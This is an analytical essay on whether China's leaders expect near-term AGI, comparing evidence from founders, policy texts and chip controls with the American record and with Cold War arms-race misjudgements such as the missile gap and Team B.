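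Matt Sheehan told Thompson that China evaluates new evidence about AI "without the conclusion in mind." His claim is more about how China's leaders think than about what they have concluded. If he is right, one very impressive result could change their minds quickly, since they have no firm view to defend.

### What the founders say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI." Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is, not simply to make money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and predicted that AI would go on to improve itself into superintelligence. Earlier that year he had given a more commercial reason for wanting AGI, arguing that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output.

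Other Chinese technologists disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI. Song-Chun Zhu thinks most people at companies who talk about AGI are trying to raise money, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. However, his own AGI institute in Beijing competes with those companies for attention.

The most detailed statement of a founder's views is a supposed transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors, which spread across the Chinese internet that July and was probably not meant for the public. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says each new model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, because that lets the company build the next one faster. He calls this "the fastest route to AGI". He expects no single critical point, but thinks progress may become non-linear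 as AI speeds up AI research. He is describing an early form of recursive self-improvement, with people still doing part of the work.

Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it reported in Fortune (2026) that he suspended a new round of fundraising partly because the leak frustrated him. His frustration doesn't show that the transcript is real, since a forgery might have frustrated him just as much. But TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had already reported in May that he was telling investors AGI research came before profit. The general argument is therefore probably his, though analysts shouldn't rely on the exact wording.

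### Do founders' beliefs tell us about Xi's?

Johnson takes Wu's speech and DeepSeek's success as signs that the party-state "now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but they are very weak evidence of that. Founders trying to attract investors and ambitious engineers have good reason to talk about AGI whether or not Xi believes in it, and Liang was talking about it long before DeepSeek became famous.

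Contact between the founders and the leadership is somewhat better evidence. Xi met Liang in February 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited the founder of another AI company, MiniMax, to a meeting in early 2026. A state-backed chip investment fund was also due to join DeepSeek's funding round. So China's leaders have probably heard the case for AGI from people who believe it.

That doesn't mean they accepted it. At the meeting with Xi, the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. After Liang discussed the government's 2025 work report with Li Qiang, the report promised more AI applications and AI-enabled phones. In the leaked transcript, Liang says "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* warns against taking this literally, since he was reassuring investors that he would manage their money carefully. But it would be a strange thing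 to say if he were running a secret national project.

Founders' statements are more useful as a guide to what the leaders may come to believe. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe sincerely in the dangers of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. He cites China's efforts to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel and cement. A government that only wanted secure energy supplies would have little reason to do either.

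Chan's test would work for AGI too. Analysts would need to find Beijing doing something expensive that made sense if AGI was coming but did little for industry, security or national pride. No Chinese AI policy known so far is as clear a sign as the move away from coal.

### AGI through robots

Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the world. Zhang Peng describes the process as a loop. Engineers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it hands and feet. It decides what to do using a world model, which predicts the physical results of an action. It then compares the result with its prediction, corrects itself and tries again.

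Supporters of this approach think text alone is too limited. Wu argues that written data contains only what people have already expressed, while a machine in the physical world can keep collecting more. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University scientist who began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from talking to people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally in the real one. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents Chinese scientists' doubts that language models will be enough.

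Qian argues that if Beijing did decide to race, it might spend money on robots and on recording what they do, so a foreign analyst who watched only the largest chip clusters could miss the effort. Qian adds that local governments already fund training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, though they could be doing so simply to replace ageing workers.

Her other lesson is that companies, as well as the Shanghai Innovation Institute, may do such research under another name. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code but did not mention recursive self-improvement. Automated programming is useful to a company whatever its managers believe about AGI.

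Qian also suspects that the chip shortage helps to explain why the robot route is popular. Researchers with too few chips have a reason to prefer a theory in which chips matter less, and some might change their minds if they could buy all they wanted. Not everyone in China shares the theory. Liang expects DeepSeek to eventually work on robots, but according to ChinaTalk he calls world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence. He thinks self-improving software will come first and then solve robotics.

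The popularity of the robot route lends little support to the near-term reading, because most researchers who favour that route expect it to be slow. Qian describes their loop as "far slower to close" than the software version, which fits the hedging reading better.

### Is anyone mirror-imaging?

Chan accuses Washington of projecting its own ideas onto Beijing by assuming that China must be racing to AGI because America is. According to Geopolitechs, this can happen because Chinese officials say little about AGI, and Americans who discuss it every day fill the gap with their own assumptions, occasionally including that China has a hidden Manhattan Project.

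The accusation of mirror-imaging is fair when politicians and executives describe China's plans without citing any Chinese evidence. It is much less fair to Hannas, Chang and Johnson, who work from Chinese documents. Johnson's usual mistake is to treat statements by a company, a city and a ministry as the opinion of one state. Hannas and Chang come closer to mirror-imaging when they say both sides have the same endgame. They may well be right that Chinese and American scientists mean the same thing by "AGI", but that doesn't show that Xi shares American ideas about when it will arrive or what it could do in a war.

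Chan's argument is open to the same charge. His three signs of a race, which concern chips, compute and open models, are roughly what an American would expect to see in one. None has clearly appeared. For example, Chinese laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The lack of clear signs is good evidence that Beijing isn't running an American-style race, but weaker evidence that it isn't running a different kind.

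Analysts can also overstate how differently the Chinese think about AGI. Liang's plan to use each model to build the next would be familiar to anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How expert opinion moved

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China was racing to AGI. It judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government, and that the Believer's best argument was DeepSeek's sudden success. It said the verdict could change if the government or large investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone.

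Wu's speech that September was the next event to unsettle the sceptics. An NBC News article, summarised in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), presented the speech as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about applications. Johnson published his analysis the same month as NBC's article. But many people were unmoved. In December Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said "thank god" that China did not strike him as "that AGI-pilled". Chan reached a similar conclusion in February 2026.

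The half-sentence on AGI in March's Five-Year Plan had more effect on specialists. Qian wrote afterwards that the old reading was becoming harder to sustain. The DeepSeek leak followed, and by September Thompson found that certainty about China's lack of interest was "weakening". He cited the leak and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, their term for AI that could govern its own improvement without people.

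Most of this evidence concerned companies and scientists, and opinion about the leadership changed less. In September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described China as "obsessed with state control and adoption". In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke thought Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of AI turning on humanity.

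Chinese officials gave mixed signals that month. The foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". But when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The White House used the term "super intelligence" when it announced the agreement, so the term may reflect American thinking more than Chinese.

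The *Qiushi* essay in November shifted opinion on whether the leadership takes the danger seriously. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan said it contained the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to expect AGI but not superintelligence.

By December 2026, specialists had changed their minds most about Chinese companies, somewhat about the leadership's fears, and hardly at all about whether Xi expects AGI soon. Only one of ChinaTalk's two conditions, the change of tone, had clearly been met. Analysts shouldn't treat the shift in opinion as extra evidence, because the specialists were all responding to the same few events.

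### Combining the evidence

In the table below, a finding "favours" a reading if it is more likely under that reading than under the others taken together, and "opposes" the reading if it is less likely.

| Finding | Near-term | Hedging | Ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Five-Year Plan includes exploring paths to AGI, with no date | Opposes | Favours | Neutral |
| Xi warned of losing control of AI, and *Qiushi* printed a warning about human survival | Neutral | Favours | Opposes |
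| The AI+ plan has targets for adoption but none for AGI | Opposes | Neutral | Favours |
| Beijing refused large-scale H200 imports but let leading laboratories buy some for training | Opposes | Favours | Neutral |
| The state is linking data centres into a rental market and has not seized private ones | Opposes | Neutral | Favours |
| Ministries and cities fund several AGI institutes, none on an emergency scale | Opposes | Favours | Opposes |
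| AI and chip staff need approval to travel abroad | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Companies may still publish their best models | Opposes | Neutral | Favours |

The travel controls count as neutral because they cover chip executives as well as AI researchers.

Simply counting the marks would exaggerate the case against the near-term reading, because the findings on adoption targets, the rental market and open models could all result from one decision to spread AI through the economy as fast as possible.

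A more cautious calculation uses only two findings that are fairly independent: what the official texts say about AGI and its dangers, and the refusal of the chips. Suppose the near-term reading starts at 20% and the other two at 40% each, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the texts are twice as likely under the near-term or hedging reading as under the ordinary-technology reading. For the chips, take the earlier figures of 15% for leaders with the near-term view and 50% for other leaders. Multiplying for each reading gives

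$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{near-term:}\quad & 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.15 = 0.06 \\
\text{hedging:}\quad & 0.4 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.40 \\
\text{ordinary technology:}\quad & 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.20
\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing each by their total of 0.66 gives about 9% for the near-term reading, 61% for hedging and 30% for ordinary technology. If leaders with the near-term view would refuse the chips 30% of the time, perhaps because they feared sabotage, the near-term reading rises to 17% and hedging falls to 56%. An analyst who ignored the chips would get 25%, 50% and 25%, with hedging still the most likely.

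The results are rough because the inputs are judgements, but hedging is the most likely reading under all of these assumptions. A reasonable estimate is about 60% for hedging, 30% for ordinary technology and 10% for the near-term reading. The low figure for the near-term reading is more reliable than the gap between the other two, because it is based on Beijing's actions as well as its publications.

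Part of the 60% for hedging belongs to the possibility that Xi simply hasn't decided, which is close to what Sheehan describes.

The result depends most on whether the official language about AGI and its dangers reflects what the leaders think. Scientists may have supplied the phrase in the Five-Year Plan, and diplomats may have wanted the warnings. If the leaders just let the wording pass, the texts would be equally likely under every reading. The hedging and ordinary technology readings would then tie at about 47% each. Including the adoption targets and open models, which the calculation left out, would put ordinary technology ahead.

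No similar change of judgement would make the near-term reading the most likely. Even if Beijing had released the chips in Hong Kong instead of refusing them, the same assumptions would put the near-term reading at 36% and hedging at 43%.

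## What do the same methods say about Washington and other governments?

An analyst in Beijing who wants to know whether Washington expects AGI has far more to read than an American studying Beijing. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Donald Trump took no formal questions in China but held a press conference once he was home (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*). Advisers who leave office give long interviews about what they believed at the time. The analyst can therefore apply the usual tests to American texts, spending and controls, then compare the results with officials' own accounts, which have no equivalent in China. These accounts are only a partial check, because officials tailor what they say to their audience.

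The American record looks contradictory.

| Date | Event | Reading it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2025 | The Biden administration restricts chip sales to China, then to much of the world | Near-term or hedging |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI | Near-term |
| August 2025 | A White House adviser dismisses the idea of imminent AGI | Ordinary technology |
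| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Near-term |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sell H200 chips to China | Ordinary technology |
| June 2026 | Trump asks companies for early access to their strongest models | Hedging |
| September 2026 | Trump scoffs at warnings of catastrophe, then renames AI "super intelligence" | Ordinary technology, then near-term |
| November 2026 | Trump praises AI's riches and promises "joint guardrails" with China | Any of the three |

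An analyst who trusted the third column would have to report that Washington changes its mind every few months.

### What officials say they believed

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* in March 2025 that systems deserving the name AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. He also expected them to bring large military and intelligence advantages. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser and a more senior official, was less definite in an October 2024 speech, saying the government had to prepare for the whole range of paths that AI might take by 2030 and beyond. Biden's own expectations are much less clear.

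Trump's first advisers mostly rejected Buchanan's forecast. Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy in the White House, wrote in August 2025 that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. In The Wire China that September, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found the new administration more sceptical about AGI than the old one, and more interested in keeping the world using American technology.

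By late 2026 the administration had no single view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly feared that a China with superintelligence could disable American nuclear forces, which fits the near-term reading. But on 21 September Trump mocked people who predict that AI will kill everyone and said robots would not attack humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Six weeks later, Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (2026) described him praising the "riches" AI was bringing, as local opposition to it grew. Bessent handles the AI talks with China, so Beijing may hear more of his view than of the president's.

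### Advisers taken for the government

The call for a Manhattan Project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congressional leaders appoint its members, and it can advise Congress, but it can't fund such a project or give the president orders. Biden left office two months after the call without starting one, and the next administration doubted that AGI was near.

An analyst who mistook the commission's recommendation for government policy would have greatly overestimated the chance that Washington's leaders hold the near-term view. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 20%. The commission might make its recommendation 30% of the time if the leaders hold that view and 25% of the time if they don't, since its members form their own opinions. The recommendation then raises the probability to 23%. An analyst who took it for government policy might lower the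 25% to 2%, thinking that sceptical leaders would rarely issue it, and would arrive at 79%.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the commission's recommendation as one of the "growing calls" for the government to become more involved in advanced AI research. An analyst who counted both documents as separate evidence would be counting the commission twice. The report itself claims that private American laboratories believe they are about to build superintelligence. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what the government believes.

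Other influential Americans opposed the idea. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). But Wang had told Trump in January that America must win the AI war, so Beijing could have counted him as either a supporter or an opponent.

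Headlines and private essays add to the confusion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper under the title "The US's superintelligence strategy", but the strategy was RAND's proposal, and its main advice was to keep options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage". The essay is probably the clearest statement of the near-term view in English, but it had no official standing.

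### Private money and public programmes

Spending would have misled the analyst too. In the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a specialist on Chinese AI says there is a particular focus on AGI in the United States and cites the amount of money going into it. That fairly describes some American companies, but they were spending their shareholders' money and would have had commercial reasons to do so under almost any president. The Wire China article describes the race to AGI as one between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

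Observers abroad can easily miss the line between state and company because presidents like to associate themselves with large private investments. Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, from the White House on his second day in office, but the money was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, was at least a government programme. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces the text of his order. He presented AI as a defining arena of global technological competition, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*, and compared the effort needed with the Manhattan Project. An analyst who had waited a year for Washington to adopt the commission's idea might have thought it was now doing so.

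The instructions further down were much more modest. In the Federal Register text, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump told the energy secretary to set up a shared research platform, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, for scientists to use on problems such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. He set no goal of building AGI, and a president can't appropriate money by executive order. The programme would be consistent with a leadership that saw AI as a very good scientific tool.

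Washington also uses stock phrases, such as "dominance," and they are weak evidence of what it believes about AI, just as China's are. In a December 2025 order on a national AI framework, Trump wrote that American leadership would promote "dominance across many domains" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Six months later, he promised "global AI dominance" in an order largely about protecting computers from hackers (Federal Register, 2026).

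### When "super intelligence" means AI

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He signed the order a week later (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The order uses "super intelligence" for whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. A spam filter could qualify. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition.

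Trump's reasons for the new name had little to do with forecasts. He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He let his Truth Social followers choose between two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of the vote in a poll that drew over 50,000 responses (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In October he called people who kept using the old term "the enemy", although the order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*). By late November he was saying the new term would be mandatory in the United States (Sputnik, 2026, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*).

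A Chinese analyst who counts appearances of "superintelligence" in federal documents will therefore find a surge from October 2026, but it will be almost no evidence of what Trump expects. Americans face the same problem with 通用人工智能, except that the double meaning of "superintelligence" is now official.

The name may still show whom Trump has been listening to. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, points out that "superior intelligence", which Trump also uses, resembles the language of technology executives who see AI more as an emerging mind than as a tool. Their influence is plausible, and Chinese scientists may similarly have supplied the Five-Year Plan's phrase about AGI.

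The new name also makes it harder to infer what Beijing believes. After the September summit, the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), so they may simply have been talking about AI.

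The phrase in which Trump sounds most worried, that superintelligence "may be too super", is similarly easy to misread. jacquesthibs took the title of a post about the November summit from it. But the Russian state outlet RT had reported Trump using the phrase in mid-October, so it isn't good evidence that Xi alarmed him at the summit.

### Controls did better

Chip controls tracked officials' stated beliefs more closely than any of these texts did. The Biden administration steadily tightened them, and The Wire China article says it reportedly did so partly to secure a lead in AGI. Trump's more sceptical officials dropped Biden's worldwide chip export rule in May 2025 and agreed to allow H200 sales to China that December. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the value of denying China chips depends heavily on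 whether superintelligence is close. It also wrongly claims that AI had reached a plateau, but its argument doesn't rely on that.

Two administrations are a small sample, and Trump had other motives. He arranged for the government to take a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales. He tightened chip controls again just before meeting Xi in November 2026, perhaps because he had become more worried about Chinese AI or because he wanted something to bargain with.

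Even when the controls correctly indicated what officials in Washington believed, the official reasons for them did not. In October 2022 the Commerce Department justified its chip rules by citing China's weapons programmes and military use of AI, and did not mention AGI. An analyst in Beijing who read only that justification would have missed the expectation that Buchanan later described.

Controls on American models are more ambiguous evidence. Trump's June 2026 order asked companies for about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Officials who feared AI-assisted hacking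 would want early access whatever they thought about AGI. The shorter period suggests that officials weren't very frightened, or that the companies lobbied effectively. In September the vice-president was still promoting cooperation with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

### How Chinese readers see Washington

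Xi set the official line in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China. Chinese commentary on AI mostly follows that line. For example, experts in *Global Times* saw a single plan behind both sides of the American debate over a slowdown.

The scholar Jiang Yuhao sees hype, arguing in an essay for the journal *Cultural Aspect* that the new name does nothing about AI's failure to make most of the economy more productive (summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Jiang says the gains have stayed with software developers and data-centre operators, that AI can't acquire the unwritten knowledge of factory workers, and that a few large companies steer research towards replacing people. Jiang proposes open-source models and practical tools for workers, citing China's AI+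 plan as an example.

Jiang's description of current models as useful mainly for editing documents and summarising meetings was badly out of date in October 2026. Jiang also judges Washington by the goals of Beijing's own policy, which is close to mirror-imaging. But Jiang was right that the renaming didn't reflect a technical advance.

None of these readers seems to consider that some American officials sincerely expect AGI soon. Chip controls look like containment whether the people who wrote them feared a Chinese AGI or only wanted to protect American industry, so they give a reader who expects containment no evidence of what those people believed about AGI. Xi may get better analysis in his private briefings. Beijing's published accounts of its dealings with Trump reveal little, and jacquesthibs found China's official record of the Shenzhen meeting short and uninformative.

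### Other governments

British leaders have talked about superintelligence more openly than most. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned that in extreme and unlikely cases people could lose control of AI completely, and his government created an institute to test advanced models. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, predicted that AI would be close to AGI by the end of the parliament, due in 2029. But the institute's first £100 million was roughly what OpenAI had spent training GPT-4. Britain was preparing for AGI without trying to build it, which fits the hedging reading. An analyst who looked only at chip purchases would have missed these preparations.

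The European Union offers an unusually good chance to check a leader's forecast against its sources and her government's actions. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Documents later obtained by campaigners showed that the Commission had relied heavily on public statements by the heads of AI companies. The Commission also made no emergency effort of the kind such a forecast would call for. Anyone studying Xi would value a dated prediction like von der Leyen's, but hers rested on very little evidence.

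The Gulf states' chip purchases are weak evidence that they hold the near-term view. The United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025 and sought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips a year for it, and Saudi Arabia set up a state AI company, Humain. But both countries also want income to replace oil, and much of the computing is for foreign customers. Abu Dhabi has also invested in American AI companies, which is a sensible hedge for a government that can't build the best models itself.

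Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and analysts have quoted him ever since. Russia's 2019 AI strategy discussed "strong" AI that can think and adapt as people do, and called it a difficult scientific problem. Russia has done little on the scale Putin's remark implies, partly because sanctions have made advanced chips scarce. Putin may believe what he said but be unable to act on it, so neither his words nor Russia's small computing capacity is enough to establish whether he does.

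### What this does to estimates of Beijing

The American case weakens the evidence from Chinese texts. Washington justified its chip rules without mentioning AGI while a White House adviser expected it soon, so the term's absence from China's AI+ plan is even weaker evidence of Beijing's expectations than it seemed. A president can also put "super intelligence" into every federal document because he dislikes the word "artificial", so half a sentence in a Five-Year Plan is weak evidence that Xi takes AGI seriously.

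The American case also weakens the argument from restraint. The Biden White House had a senior adviser who expected AGI within about four years, but it did not start a crash programme or seize private compute. The comparison with Beijing is loose, because no American government has had to decide whether to refuse a rival's chips. Still, the case suggests that leaders who expect AGI soon may act less drastically than that belief would lead us to expect.

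Suppose the American record leads us to change two inputs in the earlier calculation for Beijing. The weight given to the official texts falls from 2 to 1.5, and the chance that leaders with the near-term view would refuse the H200s rises from 15% to 30%. Hedging is then still the most likely reading, but it falls from 61% to 51%, while ordinary technology rises from 30% to 34% and the near-term reading rises from 9% to 15%.

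We should lower our confidence in those numbers by more than we lower the numbers themselves. An opinion article in The Western Journal maintains that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence, but Bessent's warnings suggest that at least one member of Trump's cabinet does. Trump often talks about AI in public, yet it is hard to tell when he expects superintelligence, or whether he has a date in mind. Xi says much less, and nobody who has left his inner circle has given an interview on the subject.

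## How have misread rivals fed arms races?

A government that wrongly believes a rival is racing may start an arms race. It builds weapons for protection, the rival sees them and builds more of its own, and each side takes the other's buildup as proof that it was right to worry. American and Soviet leaders did this several times during the Cold War, although historians disagree about how much of the buildup came from misjudgement and how much from domestic politics.

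### The security dilemma and the spiral

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. No world government can protect states or enforce their promises, so each state arms to protect itself, and its weapons can make other states less safe even if it means them no harm. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, adds that learning a rival's intentions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a peaceful rival may become aggressive later and can't guarantee that it won't.

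In a 1976 book, Jervis described how a rivalry can spiral. A government threatens or punishes a rival that is mostly afraid, and the rival becomes more hostile. The government decides that its first response was too mild and punishes the rival again, and this repeats until two countries with a minor disagreement are close to war. The governments involved find this hard to notice. They think circumstances forced them to act, assume the rival knows this, and therefore see its reaction as unprovoked malice.

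Jervis contrasted this with the opposite case, which he called deterrence, where the rival wants to expand and concessions encourage it to demand more. When the government later says that it will fight, the rival may not believe it. Although threats are dangerous against a frightened rival and concessions are dangerous against an aggressive one, both kinds of rival may build the same weapons, so the weapons alone may not reveal which kind a government faces.

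MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on Jervis's chapter, lists conditions that make concessions riskier. One is that the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it will then see any concession as weakness. Another is that the concession gives the rival resources it can use to take more. Giving a rival advanced chips carries this second risk, unlike promising not to sabotage its data centres.

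Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the same chips can train a model to find software flaws for engineers to fix or for hackers to exploit.

### The German atomic bomb

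German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany, with its head start and excellent scientists, would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of the danger. The Manhattan Project, which eventually followed, cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

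Germany had no comparable effort. In June 1942 its physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of labour and raw materials, and its leaders decided against a crash programme.

The Americans learned this only when a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe, searching laboratories and questioning physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its members found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that German work was still at an early stage. In April 1945 they reached Haigerloch, where German scientists had built an experimental reactor in a cave. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which an American reactor had done in December 1942.

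Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl think the scientists were right to urge a crash programme in 1942, given how little they knew (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). That seems fair. A German bomb was plausible, and it would have been such a catastrophe that even a modest probability justified a great deal of effort.

Continuing the project after the evidence changed is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but no other scientist left for that reason. By then the project had its own momentum and the war with Japan was still going on. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

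The project also helped create a new rival. American secrecy had already led Georgy Flerov to warn Stalin about a bomb, and Soviet spies then stole enough of the design to speed up their country's work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The bomber and missile gaps

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same few M-4 bombers past foreign observers more than once, which made the fleet look much larger. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years. Soviet factories built only about 90 M-4s, and the bomber couldn't reach most of the United States and return. Meanwhile, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, including medium-range ones.

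The alarm then moved to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that he could have several hundred ICBMs as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Army and Navy doubted this, but their views had little influence.

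By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had no such force. It had four ICBMs in service, at a single site, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that he hoped to convince the Americans they were too far behind to compete. But the Americans couldn't check his claims, so they built as fast as they could in case he was telling the truth.

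The United States kept building missiles after learning that the Soviet lead it had feared did not exist, and by the mid-1960s it had about 1,000 ICBMs. Soviet leaders, who really were behind by then, began a much larger programme of their own. Ten years after American analysts first feared a Soviet lead in missiles, the Soviet Union was well on its way to having one, and by the early 1970s it had about 1,500 ICBMs.

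### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write a competing estimate. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, came to be called Team B. It accused the agency's analysts of mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders, like American ones, mainly wanted to deter an attack. Team B thought Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

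Some of Team B's forecasts were badly wrong. The panel said the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Its treatment of missing evidence was worse. The panel found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet it suggested that the navy might already have deployed one that Americans had failed to notice, rather than concluding that the system probably didn't exist. American analysts later reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's weapons.

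Similar fears about Soviet missiles were widespread. According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year in the mid-1970s, and some Americans projected that it would have 14,000 by the mid-1980s. An official count for an arms-control treaty in 1990 was about 6,600. Using Soviet documents, Podvig found that the missiles were also much less accurate than Americans had thought, so they couldn't have destroyed most American missiles in a surprise attack. He concludes that the programme was mainly meant to strengthen deterrence, which is roughly what Team B had mocked the CIA for assuming.

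American military spending rose by more than a third after inflation in the first half of the 1980s. Among other weapons, the United States built 100 B-1 bombers and deployed 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each. Podvig thinks the American sense of vulnerability was largely responsible for the build-up. Team B's share of the blame is harder to measure. Several of its members campaigned for more spending and some later joined the Reagan administration, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 probably persuaded many more Americans than Team B's secret report did.

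### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

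Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the civilian network, later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. The treaty had no inspections from which he could have learned this earlier. American double agents may have encouraged the mistake. According to Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, they had fed Moscow false reports that secret work was continuing.

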